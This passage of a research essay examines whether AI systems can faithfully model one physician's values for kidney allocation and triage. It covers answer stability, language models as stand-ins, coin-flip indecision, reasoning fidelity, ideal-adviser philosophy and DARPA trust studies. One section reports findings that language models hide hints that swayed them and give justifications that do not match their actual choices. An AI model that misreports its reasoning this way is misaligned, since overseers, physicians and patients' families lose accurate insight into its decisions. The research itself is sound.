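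A good overall score can hide poor performance on the questions that matter. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 contested ones, with stability of 99% and 86% respectively, so the highest possible score is about 96%. A model that gets 99% of the easy questions right but only 60% of the contested ones still scores 91%. Boerstler and colleagues' models of individual participants averaged 89% to 91% on questions that were mostly random pairs, and those averages don't show how the models did on contested questions.

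Errors are concentrated in contested cases partly because small mistakes in the weights matter most there. In the public survey described earlier, the log scores of the two patients in the kidney case differ by only 0.39, so an error of 0.4 in the weight on heavy drinking would be enough to reverse the prediction. The scores of the most and least favoured profiles in that survey differ by 5.68, too much for any plausible error to reverse their order.

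In easy cases, using a points table or asking almost any other physician would lead to the same choice, so there is little reason to model this particular physician. The model only makes a difference in contested cases, where it is least accurate and the physician's own answers are least stable, which is a serious problem for a delegate. Asking more questions is of limited help. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, answers to difficult questions reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but they are also the most likely to change. Repeating the difficult questions on different days would help to find the physician's usual answer, but it would take more of the physician's time.

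Some people are also much harder to model than others. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how stable their answers and session-by-session models were. For one kind of model fitted to each individual, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group (153 people) than in the most stable one (147 people). In the least stable group, models also tended to become less accurate as participants answered more questions after the training session. This happened for three of the four sessions the researchers used for training, though the study lasted only about two weeks.

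Many of the people with more stable answers gradually simplified their approach, relying more on the one or two facts they cared about most. They may have grown tired or worked out what they really thought. If the physician starts by weighing eight facts and ends up considering only life expectancy, either a model of the first session or a model of the last could be considered faithful. Someone has to ask the physician which one they would endorse, because the choices alone aren't enough to tell.

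### Language models as stand-ins

A hospital could also skip the fitting and ask a general language model to choose as the physician would. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the models answered 14 questions from an earlier survey of people. The questions were about patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants.

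The models mostly shared the human majority's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but were erratic about dependants. People favoured patients with more dependants, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice of patient on five of the 14 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Almost all the changes across the nine models involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

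People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Dickerson and colleagues see this gap as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement. That criticism is fair if the model is meant to represent a population, but the gap is weaker evidence against a model of one person. The human figure combines disagreement between people with inconsistency in individuals' own answers. A single consistent physician might also choose the less popular patient very rarely, or very often if the physician's views were unusual.

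On questions from Boerstler and colleagues' studies, the models matched people's choices when the answer was obvious, but on several divisive questions most models chose the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

Further training partly fixed this. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. When participants had to choose a patient, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. The trained models' preferences about drinking and dependants also moved much closer to the human ones. However, a simple decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78%, slightly better than the best language model.

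These trained models learned from everyone's answers together, with no information about who gave each one, so they could only learn what people tend to choose. To test whether a model could learn one person's values, Dickerson and colleagues showed larger language models 20 of a participant's answers and asked them to predict the other 20. This barely helped. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, and the best result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64%, up from 58%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers scored 77% and a small neural network scored 82%, so the language models failed to use information that the examples contained. On this evidence, a simple fitted model would have been the better choice for the physician in the kidney case. But nobody repeated the questions in this dataset, so it is unclear how close 82% is to the highest achievable accuracy.

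Newer models still differ from people, though sometimes in the opposite direction. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. In one scenario, a kidney could go to a patient with no unhealthy habits or to one who had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs before stopping. About 68% of people chose the first patient, 3% chose the second and the rest left it to chance. The models mostly left it to chance, choosing the first patient 9% of the time with extended reasoning and 25% without it.

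In a related scenario, the models rated patients as responsible for their habits almost exactly as people did, at 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. But they rated allocating a kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people. Considering it unfair is a defensible moral position, and many physicians may share it. If a physician doesn't, a model could describe the patient's responsibility just as the physician would and still make a different choice.

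The older models in Dickerson and colleagues' study almost never chose a coin flip, while newer models chose it more often. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the scenario, in which the patients were identical except for a habit that the models disregarded, rather than to a change in the models. They got the same result when they changed the wording of the random option. A hospital therefore can't assume that a language model will err in the same direction in different kinds of cases.

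Evidence on whether larger models are closer to people is mixed. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with average human answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Distance from the human answers scaled as model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. Model size explained only about half of the variation. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for 116 short moral stories, where each company's larger and more capable models were further from a sample of Americans. Both studies, like that of Hosseini and colleagues, compare models with an average, so none of them shows whether a 2026 model could learn one physician's preferences from 20 answers.

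### When the person would have been torn

Most surveys make participants choose a patient, so the resulting model always picks one, even if the person had no preference. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who were forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. A model trained on the forced answers would consistently deny kidneys to people because of one extra drink a week, which few of the participants wanted.

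McElfresh and colleagues tested whether people who flip a coin between two patients see them as tied. They gave 15 questions to 62 people who could flip a coin and 60 who couldn't. The first group chose the more popular patient 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times. The popular patients get 89% of this group's votes if the coin flips are ignored, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. The group that had to choose gave them 83%, a statistically significant difference from both estimates. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so they had a leaning but preferred not to act on it when they had the option.

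The researchers then turned five possible reasons for indecision into mathematical models. Each one gives a score to choosing the first patient (S₁), choosing the second (S₂) and flipping a coin (S₀). The chance of each response r is:

P(r) = e^(S_r) / (e^(S₀) + e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

In the simplest model, S₁ is how much more the person values giving the kidney to the first patient than to the second, S₂ is −S₁, and S₀ is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a difference of 0.2, the person flips a coin 57% of the time. With a difference of 2, the person flips a coin 27% of the time and picks the preferred patient 72% of the time. The other models differ in what makes the person more likely to flip a coin.

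The team fitted these models to 106 people who had each answered 40 questions and flipped a coin at least once, using half of each person's answers for fitting and half for testing.

| Model | When the person is torn | People for whom it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| Max-δ | One patient seems far more deserving | 11 |
| Min-U | Neither patient seems a good candidate | 8 |
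| Max-U | Both patients seem good candidates | 22 |
| Dom | Neither patient is clearly better in every respect | 0 |

Standard methods fitted best for the other 36 people. For 30 of them, the best fit was a neural network that had nearly memorised the training answers and, for the typical participant, predicted new ones worse than a random baseline. The Max-δ result is surprising because flipping a coin seems odd when one patient has a much stronger claim. With only 20 answers per person for fitting, some of these matches are probably luck. Still, no single explanation worked for everyone, and near-equality was the best explanation for only about a quarter of people.

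A model that chooses as the person would should therefore also identify when the person would have been torn. Dickerson and colleagues had difficulty training language models to do this. After training, the models chose to flip a coin more often, but over 60% of those flips came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Decision trees and neural networks fitted to each individual predicted 71% to 76% of answers when a coin flip was an option, compared with 64% to 67% when the same kinds of model were fitted to everyone's answers together. The comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of questions, but it suggests that people differ a good deal in when they hesitate.

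What a delegate should do in these cases depends on why the person hesitates. If the physician sees the patients as equally deserving, a coin flip is faithful to that view and gives both patients a chance, which matters to them even if the physician is indifferent. If the physician is torn because each patient has a stronger claim in some respects, more information or time might settle the matter, so the delegate should hand the decision back if it can. But some people flip a coin because they don't want to be the one who chooses, and handing the case back to such a physician would force them to make the choice they wanted to avoid.

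A delegate often has no time to hand a decision back. SCOT sets a one-hour limit on offers, so both patients could lose the organ if the delegate abstains. The hospital needs a fallback before the system goes live, such as a coin flip or the order of the waiting list. The physician could choose it during elicitation, as long as the survey offers a coin-flip option and asks people why they used it. The hospital must also decide how close a case has to be for the fallback to apply. In the original kidney case, the public survey predicts a 60-40 split, which some physicians would call a preference and others a toss-up.

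### From survey answers to real patients

None of these kidney studies compared people's answers with decisions they had made about real patients. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, half of the answers to repeated questions took six seconds or less. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might waver more or less, and for different reasons. A physician allocating a real kidney would also know far more than five facts about each patient, and might have met one of the patients.

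Some indirect evidence suggests that answers don't transfer easily between settings. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only a limited match between the values that 47 people endorsed in a questionnaire and the values they expressed when choosing what to do in everyday scenarios. Language models showed a similar mismatch. But the scenarios were hypothetical too, so the study can't show how people behave when the consequences are real.

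Real decisions aren't a perfect standard either. Transplant physicians usually accept or refuse a kidney for one patient, so their records contain few choices between two patients. A refusal may reflect a full operating theatre or a hospital rule, and a model that predicted it correctly would have learned about the hospital as well as the physician. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked participants who should get the kidney rather than whom they would give it to. A physician's answer to the first question may well be a better guide to their values than their record of decisions.

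A hospital could still learn a lot by running the model silently alongside the physician for several months. The hospital would record the model's choice before each real decision, and the physician would later review the disagreements without knowing which choice was the model's. Cases where the physician then preferred the model's choice would count in its favour, even though a simple accuracy score would have marked them as errors. The contested cases would need the most attention, and the hospital would have to present some of them again weeks later to check whether the physician still gave the same answer.

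## Does the model decide for reasons the person would endorse?

A model can choose the same patients as the physician but decide in a way the physician would reject. Fidelity of reasons is the extent to which a model uses the same considerations and steps as the person it models. Accuracy is a poor measure of it, because different ways of deciding often select the same patient.

Suppose the physician looks at only two facts, age and time on dialysis. If one patient is at least 20 years younger, the physician picks that patient. If the gap is smaller, the physician ignores age and picks whoever has been on dialysis longest. The hospital fits a linear model to the physician's answers, and in this model a year on dialysis offsets five years of age:

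score = 5 × years on dialysis − age

| Patients | Age gap | Physician picks | Model's scores | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, two years on dialysis; aged 70, six years | 40 | The 30-year-old, for being much younger | −20 and −40 | The 30-year-old |
| Aged 50, five years; aged 60, two years | 10 | The 50-year-old, for the longer time on dialysis | −25 and −50 | The 50-year-old |
| Aged 40, two years; aged 55, four years | 15 | The 55-year-old, for the longer time on dialysis | −30 and −35 | The 40-year-old |

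The top row shows the kidney case without the drinking. The model's decision matches the physician's in the top and middle rows, but in the bottom row the model denies the 55-year-old the kidney because of an age gap that the physician considers irrelevant.

If ages range evenly from 20 to 70 and time on dialysis from nothing to ten years, the physician and the linear model agree on about 87% of random pairs, and no other weighting of age and time on dialysis does noticeably better. This physician answers consistently, but a hospital that saw a score of 87% could easily blame the missing 13 points on inconsistent answers, since real people do give them. More random questions wouldn't help the linear model, because it can't ignore a small gap and still count a large one. A few well-chosen questions would expose the problem, such as pairs 15 years apart in age in which the older patient has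 waited slightly longer.

### How people explain their choices

Real people do use rules like this. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public online. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation and to name the facts about patients that should count. Each person then talked through three choices, each between two patients. The interviewers built the first choice around facts the person had called relevant. The other two came from questions that Boerstler and colleagues' participants had answered inconsistently.

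Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter, and considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because they thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, which probably suggested that threshold. Two wanted age to count only against patients much older than the others, which is close to the physician's rule.

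People also combined facts in different ways. When the choice was hard, some went by the one fact they cared about most, while others gave each patient a point for every advantage and compared the totals. In one hard choice, two participants each based their decision on a single fact, but one picked the patient who would gain more years of life and the other picked the patient who had waited longest.

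Participants who agreed that a fact mattered could still disagree about why. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Two physicians, one with each view, might give identical answers in a survey that lists drinks per day before diagnosis. But they would disagree about a patient who drank heavily, stopped ten years ago and has been careful ever since. A model fitted to either physician's answers would give drinking the same weight, so it would have to treat that patient the same way for both.

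Some participants had no settled reasoning for a model to copy. Four changed their views during their interviews. One of them first dismissed working hours after the transplant as irrelevant, then started using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their minds. An interview like this may partly create a person's reasons as well as reveal them.

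Keswani and colleagues also could not check whether people had actually decided for the reasons they gave in the interviews. They did find some support for simpler models. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each fact a weight came closest to their own method, though these participants could rank the weights but not put numbers on them.

### Teaching a model the person's rules

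A model can partly capture these rules by learning how a person treats each fact before it adds the facts up. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this with "editing rules", which turn each raw fact into a contribution to the patient's score. The contribution might rise steadily, jump at a threshold or stay at zero. The model adds up each patient's contributions and turns the gap between the two totals into a probability, as the linear model does with its log scores. If every contribution rises or falls in a straight line, this model is the same as the linear one. Cousins and colleagues also let one fact change how the model treats the others.

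The tests used answers from 55 people in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, and from five invented decision-makers who followed rules taken from the interviews. For the real people, the new model correctly predicted 90% of answers in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for the linear model. For the invented decision-makers, the new model correctly predicted 89% of answers and the linear model 85%.

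The curves fitted to one real participant suggest that this person cared whether a patient had any dependants but hardly about how many, and considered years of life gained only when the patient had no dependants. The new model predicted 78% of the participant's answers and the linear model 76%. Each figure varied by about four or five points between repeated tests, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer the new model. The invented decision-makers are better evidence, because the researchers knew their true rules and could see that the model had recovered them. The results support the modest claim that a model can reason more as people do without losing accuracy. Only further questions to the real participant could settle whether the curves describe that person's reasons.

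Even this model can't reproduce the physician's rule, because it edits each patient's facts separately, while the rule depends on the age gap between two patients. For example, suppose three patients aged 30, 45 and 60 have been on dialysis for two, four and six years. The physician prefers the 45-year-old to the 30-year-old and the 60-year-old to the 45-year-old, because each gap is only 15 years and the older patient has waited longer. But the physician prefers the 30-year-old to the 60-year-old, because that gap is 30 years. No model that gives each patient a fixed score can produce this cycle of preferences.

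If all three patients needed the same kidney, the physician's rule would either give no answer or give one that depended on which two patients the physician compared first. Physicians may not know that their own rule is circular, and many would want to change it once they saw that. A perfect copy of someone's reasoning can therefore include steps that the person wouldn't endorse.

### Whether users want a system that reasons as they do

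Keswani and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that AI researchers should learn to build systems that reason as their users would and report this reasoning truthfully, though they don't claim that such systems are always best. Users who rely on a system in high-stakes decisions want to know where it might fail, and they can judge that more easily when it uses considerations they recognise. Some users also want a system that acts for them on a moral matter to do so for what they regard as the right reasons. These points support the argument from trust mentioned earlier.

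To find out what people want, they surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. "Process-Hidden AI" can't explain how it reached its output. "Machine-Reasoning AI" explains itself accurately, but its reasoning is very different from the user's and can feel foreign. "Human-Reasoning AI" also explains itself accurately, and reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants were to assume that all three were equally accurate.

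86.6% of participants said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning system. Participants then chose a system for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning for five, including medical allocation, advice on a moral dilemma, bail or parole decisions and the choice of military targets. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud, and towards the hidden process for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

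Participants also imagined running a hospital that uses AI to allocate kidneys when short of staff, and rated what they would want from the system. Most rated accuracy essential. Over 25% considered it essential that the system decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another 25% called this very desirable. More than half gave one of these two ratings to truthful explanations, the ability to adjust the system's reasoning, and correction of their own systematic errors and biases. When they ranked six systems of equal accuracy, the favourite had human-like reasoning that they could easily understand and modify.

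The wording may explain part of these preferences, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. The description also refers to the reasoning of a sensible person in general, so the choices across the 16 tasks don't show that people want a system to reason as they do. The kidney ratings do concern the participant's own decisions, and they show weaker support. In a separate question about trust, participants rated from 0 to 5 how much five qualities mattered in high-stakes and low-stakes situations. Deciding as the participant would want mattered only 0.37 points more when stakes were high, the smallest difference among the five, while clear explanations mattered 0.80 points more.

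All participants lived in the United States and were used to online surveys, and 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Keswani and colleagues call for surveys in other countries. A survey of transplant physicians and patients would be just as useful, because members of the public who imagine running a hospital won't have to explain a refusal to anyone.

### The case for judging by accuracy alone

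Many people would say that a system's reasoning doesn't matter as long as its decisions are good. The position paper quotes Korteling and colleagues (2021), who hold that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance". Insisting on familiar reasoning could also do harm, because a system that reasons as doctors do may share their blind spots and miss errors that an unfamiliar method might catch.

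Keswani and colleagues reply that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but that people want more in some settings. They add that the results of Cousins and colleagues suggest people can sometimes have both. In response to the worry that modelling one person's reasoning would take too much data, they propose starting with narrow tasks and asking people to describe their reasoning instead of inferring all of it from their choices.

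A stronger reply is that accuracy means different things in different tasks. A forecast of how long a transplanted kidney will last can turn out right or wrong, and a hospital that has checked thousands of them can reasonably ignore how the software makes them. But no later event shows that the choice of who should get the kidney was correct. A moral-value model is accurate only in the sense that it matches the physician's answers, and the hospital can check this only in cases the physician has already judged. The reasons behind the model's choices are therefore evidence about how it will behave in the next case, as with the 55-year-old.

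This reply leaves open whether reasons would matter if a model matched the physician in every possible case. Some people would be satisfied with such a model, but others would still object. A patient's family, for example, may want a justification that someone stands behind, which a list of matching answers doesn't provide. But hospitals won't have such a model in practice, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has grounds to care about how a delegate reasons. Unfamiliar reasoning is less of a risk in an adviser, and may be an advantage, because a human can compare the suggestion with their own judgement.

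### When a language model explains itself

With a fitted model, readers can at least see the actual reasons for a choice. The linear model shows that the 40-year-old scored five points higher because of age, however much the physician dislikes that reason. A language model, by contrast, can write a paragraph that sounds exactly like the physician even if something else determined its choice.

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for treating this reasoning as the real basis for the answer. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and changing it must change the answer. If the model would pick the 30-year-old whatever reasoning it wrote, that reasoning is a rationalisation.

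Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 exam questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training methods predicted them better than model size did. When a hint played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the model failed to mention it almost half the time. In a hospital, a remark in the patient's file about what the head of department would prefer could likewise sway a model without appearing in its reasoning.

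The exact percentages depend on how researchers define acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers may just leave out detail. Either way, a family given only the final explanation would probably not learn about the remark in the file.

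*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the wider evidence as showing that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models often keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. Choosing between two patients doesn't require a long calculation, so the written reasoning may well have little effect on the decision.

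Studies of moral dilemmas give more direct grounds for concern. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 versions of a self-driving car dilemma. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards. A hospital could therefore get a different kind of justification by changing the order of its instructions. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas and also found that requiring an explanation significantly changed how models behaved.

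Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Another language model graded the justifications on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults, and each model scored much the same on every dilemma. Most models' choices broadly fitted their justifications, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds. Stage is a coarse measure, though, since two stage 5 arguments can rest on different considerations. Kasat and colleagues also accept that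 behaviour alone can't show whether a model's moral reasoning is genuine.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models adapt their justifications to who appears to be asking. A model that acts for a particular physician, with a description of the physician's values in its instructions, may well justify any choice by appeal to those values.

The hospital can test whether the model's stated reasons explain its choice. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor that the model's reasoning called decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model wrote that it chose the 70-year-old because of six years on dialysis, the hospital can change six years to two and run the case again. If the model still chooses the 70-year-old, its explanation was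 wrong or incomplete. Passing hundreds of such tests would justify some trust in the model, but a well-written explanation alone justifies very little. The hospital could test the physician the same way, since people can also be wrong about their own reasons.

### Three versions of one person

So far the physician's choices and reasons have come from the same person in the same frame of mind. But a person's choices and reasons often conflict, and the designer has to decide which to follow. The position paper gives the example of a hiring manager who says they value educational diversity but favours candidates with degrees from elite universities.

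Suppose she has two equally experienced applicants, one from a famous university and one from a local college that nobody on her team attended. A model of her choices would pick the first applicant, while a model of her stated values would pick the second. A third model might be built to predict what she would decide if she were calm, well informed and had time to think. That decision depends on facts about her that are in neither her record nor her statement. She might learn that elite degrees don't predict good work in her team and be dismayed by her record. Or she might admit that she praised varied schooling because it was expected of her, and that she trusts elite universities for reasons she is willing to defend.

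Machine learning has mostly used choices, which are plentiful and show what people do when they have to give something up. But choices also reflect habit, fatigue and prejudice. Stated values leave out much of this, but people can hold them without giving anything up, and they are often too vague to settle a case. "I value varied schooling" doesn't specify how much experience a model should trade for it. These problems make the third version attractive, and the position paper leans towards it in calling for AI that reasons as its users would "given sufficient time and information".

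Philosophers have worked on this idea for decades in what are called ideal-adviser theories. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed and clear-thinking Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton holds that this is what makes them good for him. Michael Smith argues similarly in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of that person would want them to do in their actual circumstances.

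In both theories, the ideal self advises the actual self rather than just setting an example. A well-rested physician with perfect information might decide between the two kidney patients immediately but advise the actual physician, exhausted at four in the morning, to call a colleague.

Neither theory quite fits allocation. Railton's example is about what is good for Lonnie himself, whereas the physician is deciding who else should get a kidney. Smith's theory covers moral reasons, but he expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires. If he is right, the ideal version of any physician would choose the same patient, so there would be no reason to model this particular physician.

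David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be as informed as these theories need. To compare two lives properly, the adviser must know what it is like to live each one. But some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives, and an adviser who knows all the alternatives can't experience that. Going through the lives one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because earlier experiences affect later ones unless the adviser forgets them. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that taking in so much information could change someone's character and concerns. The adviser might then be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why that person should defer to the advice.

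In the kidney case, a fully informed physician would need to know what six years of dialysis feel like at 70 and what it is like to face death at 30. Someone who had lived through both might care about different things from the physician the hospital set out to model, and the order of the experiences might also affect what they cared about. These are serious objections to using full information as the standard, but they have little force against small improvements. A physician who has slept and read the latest survival figures for former heavy drinkers is still recognisably the same person. However, the theories give designers no way to tell where small improvements end.

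### Copying the person or correcting them

A designer who doesn't want to copy the physician's biases has to decide which tendencies count as biases. The designer's judgement then replaces the physician's, even though the model is still presented as a model of the physician.

The choice of correction can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose the physician's weights match those from the public survey, which give the 30-year-old a 60% chance of being picked. One designer thinks the physician is too harsh on drinkers and halves the weight on drinking, which raises that chance to 80%. Another thinks the physician is prejudiced against the old and halves the weight on age, which lowers it to 31%. Both can sincerely say they are modelling what the physician would think on reflection, and the physician's past answers can't show which is right.

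The natural reply is to let the physician decide. The position paper suggests showing people where their choices and statements conflict, asking why, and letting them say whether to change the model or the decision. They could also flag reasoning they want the system to avoid. The values would then come from the physician, using tools the designer supplies. This works well for clear mistakes. A physician who sees that they penalise drinkers twice as heavily late at night as in the morning can disown the night-time answers. Similarly, the manager can say whether her record embarrasses her.

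But the designer still has a lot of influence. The designer chooses which conflicts to show, and a physician can't reject a bias that the software never checks for. The designer's wording also affects how the physician responds. "You penalise older patients" is more likely to prompt a correction than "you give priority to patients with more years to gain", though both may describe the same weight.

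The corrections also depend on the approval of the actual physician, not an ideal one. People who review their own conduct may approve whatever makes them look fair, in which case the corrected model reproduces their stated values. Keswani and colleagues propose a safe, anonymous setting partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence on how to handle such conflicts. A physician might also later reject a correction they had approved, since four of the 20 interviewees changed their views within one conversation.

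Approving corrections one by one can also produce a model the physician never considered as a whole. If the physician agrees to halve both weights, the 30-year-old's figure becomes 55%, close to where it started, but old age and heavy drinking now both count for much less against patients who have had cancer. The interface would have to show how each set of corrections affects actual pairs of patients, including pairs the corrections weren't meant to affect.

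The physician whose preferences run in a circle has to give up at least one of three judgements, and might have no settled view about which. If so, their choice is a new decision about how to allocate kidneys. That decision can still be a good basis for a model, provided the hospital presents it as a policy the physician has adopted and doesn't claim to have discovered what they thought all along.

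Asking the physician to approve corrections therefore gives a hospital better grounds for treating the model as representing the physician than correcting it silently does, but the designer still has influence and the physician is still not an ideal adviser. The hospital could reduce these problems by keeping the uncorrected model, having someone other than the designer choose which conflicts to raise, and asking the physician for approval again some weeks later. If the physician then prefers the uncorrected model's choices without knowing which model made them, the hospital should reconsider the corrections.

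## Whether people hand decisions to a system that shares their values

Even an accurate model of a medic's values affects casualties only if someone lets it decide. DARPA's In the Moment programme has produced most of the direct evidence on whether people are more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they would, and nearly all of that evidence concerns triage.

The programme assumes that for some kinds of decisions, experts disagree and there is no right answer. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, when more than 200 people with gunshot wounds arrived at one hospital and a small team had to decide quickly whom to treat first.

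Experts do disagree. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* found that 32 physicians making rapid triage decisions used different criteria. Some relied on official checklists or frailty scores, while others looked at how many beds and respirators were free. Several said that part of the judgement came from experience and went beyond any checklist. But disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer. Two physicians may disagree because they value different things, or because one has misjudged who will survive.

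### The programme and its aims

DARPA (2023) announced four teams for its In the Moment programme. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure how people make difficult decisions, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build systems that decide the same way. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a plan to calculate an alignment score between a person and an algorithm, then test how much the score contributed to the person's willingness to delegate.

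The original plan was to study triage in small military units first and mass casualties second. Kitware describes a broader second phase, which began in April 2025. It adds cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a service running. It also aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the system decides without human oversight. Such a system is useful only if people will let it decide, whereas a medic could overrule an adviser half the time and still find it useful.

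### The trust experiments

In these experiments, alignment means how closely a system's decisions match the participant's attribute profile. The researchers build this profile, then choose systems set to profiles close to or far from it. The participant reads each system's decisions and rates how much they trust the decision-maker.

In an early test, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They measured how strongly each person tries to save the greatest number of lives and how much weight each gives to survivors' later quality of life. Alignment didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute, but a study of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

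For the next study, the team cut each scenario to six decisions, added a standard injury-severity score for each casualty, and showed participants the options the system had rejected. Alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate when the attribute was the number of lives saved, but not when it was quality of life. When the researchers recalculated the profiles by comparing each person with a larger group, the same data showed a link for both attributes.

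The new scoring may well be better, because it relies on how people answer instead of on experts' views about what each answer means. But the team developed it after the old scoring gave a disappointing result for quality of life, so the quality-of-life finding needs confirmation from new participants.

McVay and colleagues tested the same idea with the four attributes described earlier: merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each participant saw decisions from aligned systems, misaligned systems, and baseline systems with no target profile.

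Alignment predicted trust in both versions of the study. The correlation was 0.22 when a system matched people on one attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 when it matched them on several (256 ratings from 64 people). Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance.

*A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper that presents its work on the link between shared attributes and trust as a proof of concept. Two of its authors also worked on the study of 64 military staff, so it isn't fully independent support. The title of a 2025 journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, states its main finding.

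### How large the effect is

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other. Here 0.22² is 0.048, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest goes along with other things, such as how trusting each participant is in general. If both quantities follow a bell curve and two ratings are picked at random, the better-aligned system also gets the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference.

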